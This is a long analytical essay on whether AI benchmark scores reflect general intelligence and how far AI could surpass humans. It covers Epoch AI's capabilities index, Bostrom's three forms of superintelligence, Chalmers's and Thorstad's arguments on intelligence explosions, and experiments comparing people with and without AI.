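In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sort tasks by difficulty and plot the share that a system solves at each level. The area under the curve is the system's capability, and its generality depends on how sharply the curve drops.

For example, suppose there are ten levels of difficulty. One system solves every task on levels 1 to 5 and none above. Another solves half the tasks on all ten levels. Both have a capability of 5. The first is as general as a system can be, because it does everything up to its limit, while the second has a jagged profile, failing some easy tasks and solving some hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that capability and generality do not always go together in practice, and that some very specialised systems have high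 capability. Their measure also applies to one system at a time, whereas a general factor describes a group of models and can change when someone adds another model.

How general a model appears depends heavily on whether task difficulty is judged by human or AI performance. By human standards, rebooking a train ticket is easy and proving a new theorem is very hard, so a model that can only prove theorems has low generality. Benchmark stitching infers difficulty from the scores of AI models. If most models failed at rebooking tickets, the method would class it as a hard task, and failing at it would no longer look odd. The same model could therefore have a smooth profile on a scale built from AI results and a jagged one on a scale built from human results. This may partly explain why forecasters who look at the ECI and people who use the models every day form such different impressions.

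### Why the scores rise together

The simplest explanation of the common factor is scale. Bigger models trained with more computing power tend to do better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one of 29 models in which the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. More direct evidence comes from comparing different sizes of model within one company's model family. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 2 scores 98 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 106 with 13 billion, and 114 with 70 billion. Since the training method hardly differs between these versions, size and the computing power that comes with it are the obvious causes of the higher scores.

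Shared training data probably also contributes. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has learned more from it will know more law, chemistry and programming. This would produce a general factor even if learning law did not help a model with chemistry.

A less flattering possibility is that developers all aim at the same tests. Krakauer notes that companies optimise their models against known benchmarks, which has no real equivalent when psychologists test people. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect by running tests of its own and using independent ones, but acknowledges that some models' scores are probably too high. One check is to use tests that didn't exist until recently. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game that is nearly ten years old, and then its sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of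 its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's, which is somewhat easier. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the models' success doesn't come solely from what they already knew about the game. (The best human players win about 85% and 95%.)

Scale probably explains most of the factor, since it accounts for the differences within a family of models, which the other two explanations mostly can't. It would be a single cause outside the models, much as family income raises a child's marks in every subject. It is not yet known whether the models also have some internal ability that they use in every subject. Training a model further on mathematics alone could help to settle this. Better performance in law and medicine as well would be evidence of a shared ability, whereas if only mathematics improved, the factor would be due more to companies improving everything at once.

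This matters for forecasts because companies can change what they improve. If the factor mainly reflects broad training at increasing scale, a company that spent most of its money on a few profitable skills would get a model with more uneven abilities, even though scores have correlated in the past. The GPT-6.2 models may be a small example, since they have higher general scores but no gains in coding.

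### Extrapolating far above today's models

Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching a sound framework for extrapolating AI capabilities. This seems fair for the next year or so, since the ECI trend up to June 2026 gave a good forecast for October. But Ho and colleagues show that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been somewhat too low, because reasoning models were about to speed up progress. Genewein and colleagues also note that scaling laws, which predict performance from computing power, have been very accurate over a limited range and sometimes break down.

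Superintelligence is a much longer extrapolation. Among children aged 4 to 12, height, vocabulary and running speed all increase with age, so a single factor would account for most of the differences between the children in these traits. Extending that factor to age 40 would wrongly predict that people keep getting taller and faster until then. The correlation is real, but the factor reflects growth during childhood, and the three traits have different limits. AI abilities could diverge in the same way if, for example, more computing power kept improving proofs long after it had stopped improving forecasts.

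The index also loses its meaning as scores rise. At 14 points a year, the best model would go from 169 to about 309 in ten years. Long before then, models would score nearly 100% on every test that now sets the scale, so a score of 309 wouldn't correspond to any result observable today. Translating the score into task length doesn't help for long. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation to October 2028, only three years past their data, gives tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from under 3 weeks to 30 weeks. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, since few models have done well enough on them to show how hard those tests are.

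The scale also leaves out humans, because the fit uses only AI models' scores. Even a perfectly reliable ECI of 309 would therefore show how far a model was above GPT-5, but not how far it was above people. To measure that, researchers would have to give human experts the same tests, with proper time and tools, and place them on the scale too. They would probably have to place humans at several points, because people would rank much higher on some kinds of test than on others.

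Researchers could test long extrapolations better by fitting the factor to the weaker half of today's models and using it to predict the stronger half's results in each domain, on tests left out of the fit. These tests should include the work that models now do worst, such as designing experiments and dealing with errands. If the predictions held up over several generations of models, and the weakest domains kept improving along with the others, it would be reasonable to expect a model with a general score far above today's to be far better at nearly everything. If the predictions failed mainly in the weak domains, the general score could keep rising without any model becoming a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Researchers will also need tests that can be scored without a person who already knows the answer, such as proofs that a computer can check, games against strong opponents, and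 questions about events that haven't happened yet.

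## Whether speed, copies and better thinking add up, and how far they can rise

A system can do well on a benchmark because it thinks fast, makes many attempts, or has good ideas, and the score alone doesn't show which. People who expect superintelligence usually expect AI to improve in all three ways. But each has limits, and more of one can't always make up for a lack of another.

### Faster, more numerous or better

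Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms superintelligence could take. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't manage in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't, but it needn't be faster than people at ordinary tasks. The summary compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

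One fast mind can often replace a group. A mind that thinks ten times as fast as a person can do ten people's jobs in turn, without needing to coordinate them. Adding people can make up for a lack of speed only when a job splits into parts that they can do at the same time. Someone who looks up a fact online at ten times the normal speed will find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people looking separately will find it only a little sooner than one. A group may still have an advantage because its members know different things, although a single fast mind could also try several approaches.

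Faster thinking has a limited effect on a project that also depends on something slow. Suppose a team takes 100 weeks to develop a battery, with 60 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of waiting for experiments. If the team thinks 100 times faster, the thinking takes 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 40.6, which is about 2.5 times faster. Thinking a million times faster would save only another four days. Better thinking could save more. If the sped-up team chose its experiments so well that it needed only half of them, the project would take 20.6 weeks. Copies might also help if they could run some of the experiments at the same time.

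Copies are most useful when repeated attempts improve the chance of success. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 independent attempts will succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). But somebody has to recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof, so a mathematician can easily discard the 297 or so failures. Without any check, an answer picked at random from the 300 has only a 1% chance of being right. An imperfect check falls in between. A reviewer who accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept about three of each, so an accepted answer is about as likely to be wrong as right.

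The attempts also have to be independent. If every copy of a model has the same blind spot, every attempt will fail for the same reason. More copies don't help if the chance of success is zero. If the chance is one in a billion, reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes about three billion attempts, whereas a better thinker with a 1% chance per attempt needs about 300. Better thinking then has the same effect as multiplying the number of copies by ten million, though it adds nothing on a problem that everyone solves at the first attempt.

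Bostrom accepts that the three kinds are good at different tasks, but argues that each could eventually create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. People have already done this in narrow domains such as chess, where programmers who would have lost badly to a world champion wrote programs that play better than any human. But the general claim assumes that the fast mind or the large group has some chance of designing a better thinker and can recognise one.

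### What computers add

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. The last column here roughly matches them to Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence.

| Advantage | What it allows | Kind it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or exploring more options at once | Speed |
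| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind than a person can | Perhaps quality |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, or spreading over several | Speed and collective |
| Exact copying | Starting, pausing and restoring copies that keep everything the original learned | Collective |
| Sharing experience | Training every copy on what one copy went through | Collective |

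None of the six is simply better judgement. Memory comes closest, because someone who can keep a whole legal system in mind may notice a contradiction that a team of specialists would miss.

*Superintelligence 5* cites Bostrom's figures that electronic components can run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. But faster components alone don't make a faster thinker, because the brain's neurons all work at once. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) cites estimates that brains compute much faster than the machines of that time. It finds a bigger difference in communication, where machines exchange gigabits per second and people exchange bits. A person conveying 100 bits a second would need almost four months to convey one gigabit, which a machine can send in a second.

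As Genewein and colleagues describe it, Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that this bottleneck made people develop deep models of the world and of each other, because they can communicate so little. A machine that can send everything might never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but say they aren't sure this is enough.

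Copies that share experience also may not learn from another copy's decisions what they would have learned by making them, because an observer can't always tell which results the decisions caused. Suppose a doctor gives a drug only to the sickest patients, and the record shows that patients who got the drug died more often but leaves out why they were given it. A copy that learns from the record may wrongly conclude that the drug is harmful.

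It isn't clear how much a large number of copies would achieve together. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend the intelligence explosion in *Rebooting the Singularity*. One of them imagined duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would all start with the same ideas but could retrain, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to accept less and less talented people. A critic agreed that a few Avas would produce proportionally more, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory" in which everyone shared her biases.

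Adding researchers seems to have become much less productive over the history of science, though people dispute why. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, because scientists can't read or even notice most of what others produce. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought that people had made the easy discoveries first. The early Nobel-winning work took little more than some graphene and a few wires, but within years a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers and then destroying the material underneath. Copies that share everything they read could largely solve the problem of organisation, but the remaining discoveries would still be harder to make.

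### Is there a higher kind of thinking?

This leaves open whether quality differs fundamentally from speed and numbers. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan considers a mind that nobody could create just by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. His candidate is a mind without the metaphysical idea of a self, an idea that some thinkers blame for philosophical confusion and existential anxiety.

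David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, denies that there is any higher kind of thinking. In *David Deutsch*, he tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a brain can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory. The hardware limits of brains can therefore differ only in speed and memory, he argues, and technology can add both. As for software, he calls people "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain.

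The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that human brains may be unable to understand some parts of reality, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from *The Beginning of Infinity*. If the problem is speed or memory, Deutsch says, computers can help, as pencil and paper always have. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees is saying that the world isn't explicable, which Deutsch considers no better than appealing to the supernatural.

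Patel objected that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, apart from people with brain damage, what they lack is knowledge and culture, and compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel then cited the IQs of identical twins raised apart, which have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. That is possible, but inborn differences seem a simpler explanation. Deutsch's main argument could still hold if those differences were in speed and memory.

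Other critics think that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Real brains have limited memory, so a person can't understand a theory too big to fit in their head, even if a universal computer could store it. Deutsch's defenders answer that people can create more memory whenever they need it. But a person who follows a program's instructions on paper doesn't necessarily understand the program, and if anything understands it, it may be the person and the paper together. At one step a second, the person would also need about 114,000 years to do what a processor running a billion steps a second does in an hour.

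A related argument is that speed, memory and copying are only better equipment for the same mental operations, just as a crane is better equipment for the same lifting that a person does. On this view, an answer that nobody could explain to a person, even with unlimited time and background knowledge, wouldn't be intelligent. But the assumption of unlimited time matters a great deal. According to Mowshowitz, the computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.4 million lines before Anthropic used Claude to shorten it. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take over 600 days, and the reader might well lose track of the argument in the first week.

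If Deutsch is right, no thought would be permanently closed to people, so the gap between people and a superintelligence would not be like the gap between chimpanzees and people. However, Bostrom's definition requires a system to perform far better than humans, not to have thoughts that humans could never have. A system that found in an hour what would take a person 114,000 years to find would meet that requirement, at least for that task.

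### Chalmers's argument

The best-known philosophical argument that machines will get that far comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. It uses three levels, which are AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ that is more intelligent than any human, and AI++. The last is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Leaving out the time limits, the argument is:

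1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

So there will be AI++, unless something prevents machines or people from using their abilities to create it.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having babies isn't extendible, and neither is copying a brain in software, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still average. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning method or train the system for longer.

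The third premise is Good's idea that better machines will design better machines. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% better than the one before, the 49th will be over 100 times as good as the original. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are.

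Chalmers then restates the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is one thing. He replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G could be programming, and H is something we care about, such as scientific reasoning.

1. G amplifies itself. We can build systems with more G than we have, and a system with more G can build successors with proportionately more G.
2. G loosely tracks H, meaning that a large enough increase in G will always produce some increase in H.

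If both premises are true and nothing interferes, G will rise far past the human level and cause H to do the same. The argument doesn't depend on combining programming, medicine and errands into a single score, so the objection that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't refute it.

The link to H can also be indirect. An AI that is brilliant at programming but useless at medicine might be able to build another AI that is good at medicine. The general factor in benchmark scores gives some support to the second premise, but only for the abilities that companies test and over the range that models have covered so far.

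Chalmers still needs a ratio scale for G, and most mental abilities don't have one. He acknowledges that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. The second premise also requires H to have room to rise. If H is the ability to forecast events that are mostly random, for example, no amount of programming ability will raise it much.

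Chalmers's exception for "defeaters" has drawn criticism too. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that it reduces the argument to saying that something will happen unless something stops it. But Chalmers limits defeaters to things that stop systems from using abilities they already have, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The complaint would be fair if anything could count, but a machine that can't design a better one makes a premise false, so it isn't a defeater. Chalmers admits that shortages of energy or materials are harder to classify, and they are among the main reasons for doubting that the growth would continue.

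### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but disputes the predicted growth in intelligence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually slows down. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the trend in world population and found that the population would become infinite by 2026.

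Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down as well. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved over 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't shrink, the algorithm can't get more than ten times faster. And better chips require mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

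Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear gains in performance. A survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration found this pattern in all five. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Chalmers's direct evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have designed a computer. Both replies seem right, since a thesis about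 dozens of generations needs more than one example.

The objection that ideas become harder to find does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because an explosion would also increase the amount of research. Suppose AI systems do all the AI research, so that each doubling of their ability doubles the research they do per month, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If every doubling needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only in the second. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an explosion already include this effect, so the dispute is about whether the amount of research grows faster than the amount each doubling requires.

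In the accelerating case, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 48 months, which is impossible. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that the acceleration would probably stop earlier, because each round of improvement takes some physical time and growth stops accelerating once that time can't get any shorter. If a round took at least a month, the example would reach that limit at about the tenth doubling. After that, ability would still double every month.

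In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond to recent critics, including Thorstad, and separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety, and they use evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model to argue that even the strong version is plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, is more cautious. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but considers a rapid and dangerous change credible.

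Thorstad's case is strongest against the prospect of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but most definitions of superintelligence don't require that. The AI Futures Project's definition, for example, requires a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. AI might reach that level even if growth in its intelligence slowed fairly soon.

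### Ten times more computing a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on computing, and algorithms need only a third as much computing for the same result. They multiply these gains (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25) and round down to a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute". All three figures are uncertain. One recent estimate of the gain from algorithms is 6 instead of 3, which would double the total.

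If the trend continued for ten years, effective compute would grow ten billion times. For every copy that companies can run now, they could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive today. Spending probably can't keep growing at that rate. But even without more spending, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

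These figures show how cheap today's abilities could become, not how able future systems will be. More copies of a model don't make each copy smarter, and if better models need much more computing, there will be fewer copies. Genewein and colleagues say that ability could rise in a straight line if each further step takes many times more computing, or exponentially if ability grows in proportion to computing.

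The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, illustrates the slow case. Checking every route quickly becomes hopeless as cities are added. A computer that can just manage 20 cities this way could manage only 27 with ten billion times the power. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points, using methods that rule out nearly all the routes without checking each one. Genewein and colleagues argue that in AI, too, brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem and the big advances come from searching more cleverly.

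Recent AI progress looks linear on one measure and exponential on another. Epoch AI's index has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024. Over much the same period, METR's task length has doubled every three to four months, or grown 8 to 16 times a year, about as fast as effective compute. Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's is one, although it covers only software tasks and a short period. Even the chess evidence depends on whether we count Elo points or odds of winning. So we can't use the tenfold figure to predict how fast ability will grow without first defining a unit of ability.

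### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Some of the limits they list are physical. Landauer's principle, for example, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at that minimum. Most estimates of how much the brain computes are far lower, and a data centre can use over ten million times as much power as a brain.

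The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth along its surface, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. A superintelligence that fast, spread across the planet, would have to work more like a company whose offices communicate by slow post than like a single mind.

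Other limits come from mathematics. Turing proved that no program can solve certain problems, and others probably have no fast general solution. But people face these limits too, and many of the limits apply only to the worst cases. A good approximate answer is often easy to find even when the perfect one isn't.

None of these limits puts a ceiling near human ability. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached an upper limit so recently. Human brains have to fit inside a skull, run on food and use slow neurons, and none of these constraints applies to a data centre. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. They are less sure how far above it AI would get, because diminishing returns could stop progress long before physical limits do. Their list doesn't settle whether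 a superintelligence could, for instance, cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

For work like curing ageing, the tightest limit may be how long experiments take. Nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to replace experiments on people. If the only way to find out whether a drug prevents a disease over ten years is to give it to people and wait, the answer will take ten years, however intelligent the drug's designer is. A more intelligent designer might need fewer failed trials, or find an early sign in the blood that predicts the result.

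## Comparing AI with humans who have tools

Even if AI far surpasses unaided human ability, people might keep up by using it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they know of no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". Much of their case against superintelligence depends on this comparison.

### The argument from tools

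Modern people have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and technology, and say that in a sense modern humans are "superintelligent" compared with humans who had no technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they make clear that they don't expect a savanna-dweller brought to the present to predict elections.

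We can set out their argument in five steps:

1. What people can do depends mostly on their knowledge and tools, not on their biology.
2. AI is one of these tools.
3. So we should compare AI with people who use it, not with people who don't.
4. People who use an AI system can do at least as well as the system does alone.
5. So no AI system is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than the people who use it.

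Narayanan and Kapoor don't state step 4 in these words, but the conclusion depends on it. The obvious reason to believe this step is that people can always copy the system's answer.

Both sides accept that human ability isn't fixed. As evidence against a ceiling at the human level, the AI Futures Project notes that the best person in a city of a million will outperform the best in a village of a hundred, and that better tools and methods keep raising the record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that changing human ability is central to their thesis, not an objection to it.

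But the history of technology is weaker evidence for step 1 than it looks. Ancient and modern people have much the same brains, so differences between brains could hardly explain why modern people can do more. This doesn't show that the difference between a human brain and an AI running in a data centre matters little.

Step 2 also works in reverse. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI systems can use tools too, and can hire people and other AIs. Suppose an AI system plans a research project and pays fifty chemists to do the experiments. We could call this fifty chemists with a very good tool, or an AI with fifty very good tools. The results are the same either way, so we can't use them to decide which description is right. The two descriptions differ in who decides what the project is for.

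Step 3 assumes that the AI is available and willing to help. Someone playing chess against a program can't ask that program for the next move. People in a conflict with an AI system, or with a company that keeps its best system to itself, would have to rely on another system, which might be weaker. In those cases the fair comparison is with people who use the AI they can get.

### Is the claim true by construction?

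*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the claim about people who use AI "approximately true by construction", because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people. In one of its examples, people levelled off at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein shapes, and AlphaFold reached about 90%. On Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, biologists now reach 90% too, because they have AlphaFold. If a later version reached 99%, the biologists would too, so no result could show the program outperforming them.

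This charge is fair if "people acting with the help of AI" means people who make the best possible use of it. Step 4 is then true whatever the AI can do, because people can always copy the AI's answer. The AI Futures Project compares such combinations to a person standing on top of a train, who together with the train is in some sense larger than either alone. But step 4 then shows very little, because the person may add very little to what the AI can do by itself.

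If the phrase means what people actually do with AI, step 4 could be false. People ignore good advice and follow bad advice, so a team could do worse than its AI would have done alone. On this reading, the claim isn't true by construction, so we need experiments to test it.

### A standard that moves

Genewein and colleagues limit their human experts to 2010 technology, because people who could use any tool might build a superintelligence and have it do the task. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, let people use each new AI system as it arrives.

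The choice makes a big difference even when nobody disputes the scores. Suppose people and AI take the same test now and again in some later year:

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 50 | 50 |
| AI alone | 60 | 95 |
| People with AI | 70 | 96 |

The system's lead over people without AI grows from 10 points to 45. This lead measures how far machines have gone beyond unaided people. The system never outscores people who use it, but it goes from 10 points behind them to 1. That gap, the difference between the last two rows, shows whether people still add anything.

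That difference is the people's marginal contribution, and Genewein and colleagues consider using it to define superintelligence. Under what they call the "human obsolescence" definition, a system would qualify if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They think this sets a higher bar than their own definition, perhaps much higher, because people might use AI to amplify their abilities well into the range of superintelligence.

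However, people may add nothing to an AI's performance on a task even when the AI is bad at it. For example, people can't help an AI predict fair coin tosses, and the AI can't predict them either. On other tasks, people may add nothing only because they use the AI badly. A proper test should therefore score people alone, the AI alone and both together, and the people should have the training and time to work well with the AI.

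### How people can make an AI worse

Suppose a doctor who diagnoses 70 out of 100 patients correctly gets an AI that diagnoses 80 correctly, and later a better one that diagnoses 95 correctly. The doctor sees the AI's diagnosis for each patient and decides whether to accept it. We can sort the patients by who would have been right alone:

| Who is right alone | With the first AI | With the better AI |
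|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 68 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 27 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 3 |

If the doctor always accepts the AI's diagnosis, the team gets 80 right with the first AI and 95 with the better one, so the doctor adds nothing. A doctor who always knew whom to trust would raise those scores to 90 and 97.

If the doctor can't tell who is right and follows the AI in half of the disagreements, the team with the first AI gets the 60 patients on whom both are right, plus half of the 20 and half of the 10, which makes 75. With the better AI, the team gets 82.5 on average. Both results are halfway between the doctor's score of 70 and the AI's score, which is 80 for the first AI and 95 for the better one.

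A more perceptive doctor might accept the AI's diagnosis in 90% of the cases where only the AI is right, and overrule it in 60% of the cases where only the doctor is right. With the first AI, the team then scores 84, a contribution of 4 from the doctor. With the better AI, the same judgement gives a score of 93.5, a contribution of −1.5, because that AI makes so few mistakes the doctor can correct that overruling it usually does harm. To break even with the better AI, the doctor would have to accept about 96% of the diagnoses that only the AI gets right, compared with 70% for the first one.

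Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a better AI can improve both sides of the comparison. In this example, it raises the perceptive doctor's team from 84 to 93.5, but it raises the AI alone by more, from 80 to 95. The doctor's contribution depends on the difference between the team's result and the AI's result alone.

### What happened in chess

In 1985, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. He won a match against IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 but lost the rematch a year later. From 1998 he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by around 2013, though the paper gives no tournament results for that date.

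Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the human partner "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". They attribute this to how slowly humans think, and argue that most real work doesn't require long, fast calculations or very quick reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that speed doesn't explain AI's success at predicting protein shapes or at proving theorems that people had worked on for years. Slowness is hard to distinguish from other limitations, since people might solve a problem that has defeated them for decades if they could think about it in the same way for a million years. But if that counts as a limit of speed, then speed limits people in far more than chess and reactors.

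Chess is an unusually good test because programs can play thousands of games with and without a human partner, and the rules determine who won. It is less representative of work in which people have information that the AI lacks. A doctor may have noticed that a patient is frightened of needles, for example, whereas a chess player and a program have the same information about the board.

### Experiments with people and AI

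The broadest evidence on other kinds of work comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Their 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) covered 106 experiments and 370 measured effects, mostly with older kinds of AI. In those experiments, people with AI did better on average than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

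*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where people do better with AI than without it, from synergy, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Step 4 of the argument from tools falls between the two, requiring the team to do at least as well as the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the 2024 results in a way that tests this requirement more directly. Where people were better than the AI, working together raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, which is where step 4 matters most, the team fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone, so step 4 failed on average.

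*AutoAnalysis* updates this work for generative AI. AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers, repeating the process as new papers appear. By late October 2026, the agents had screened 15,495 records and included 420 papers containing 1,955 effects. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 70% of those working unaided. But the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

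Only 171 of the 1,955 effects come with a score for the AI alone, so most experiments on working with AI can't show whether the people added anything. For example, a study that finds programmers finish more work with an AI assistant doesn't show whether the assistant would have done worse without them.

The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more when it was better than they were, as with the doctor who can't tell whom to trust. This happened mostly in decision tasks. When the task was to create something, people and AI performed about equally well alone. Teams that divided the work did better on both comparisons than teams that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in new experiments, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

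The deficit of 0.35 should be interpreted cautiously. Some of it may be a statistical effect, because picking the better of two scores after an experiment tends to favour the one inflated by chance. Participants recruited from online crowdwork sites also benefited less from AI than others did, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly interested in trained people, especially in teams. The agents may also have made undetected errors in reading some studies, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

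The studies also had to be peer-reviewed, which takes time, so many of them probably tested models much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models could change the result in either direction. If they explain their answers more clearly, people may learn when to trust them. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave an explanation. But the doctor example suggests that as the AI's mistakes become rarer, people must also become much better at deferring to it, or their contribution will fall.

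An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that the benefit of pairing a person with an AI also depends on how well the AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. People worked with AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in this respect. The researchers measured this separation as the chance that an AI was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. For each 10-point rise in that chance, the team's accuracy rose by about 2 points relative to the better of the person and the AI.

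Joint credit for a proof doesn't show what each partner contributed. To measure a mathematician's marginal contribution to a proof found with an AI, we would need to know how the AI would have done alone. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's AI has generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. People probably didn't contribute much to the reasoning in most of them, although they chose which problems to give the AI.

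### Setting goals and judging results

In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. AI is speeding up the coding, which Narayanan estimates was perhaps a third of the work. Even if coding took no time, a project would still take about two-thirds as long as before. People could therefore contribute nothing to the code and still be essential to the project. Narayanan compares this to the change from rowing boats to ships with engines, whose crews no longer move the vessel but still have to steer it.

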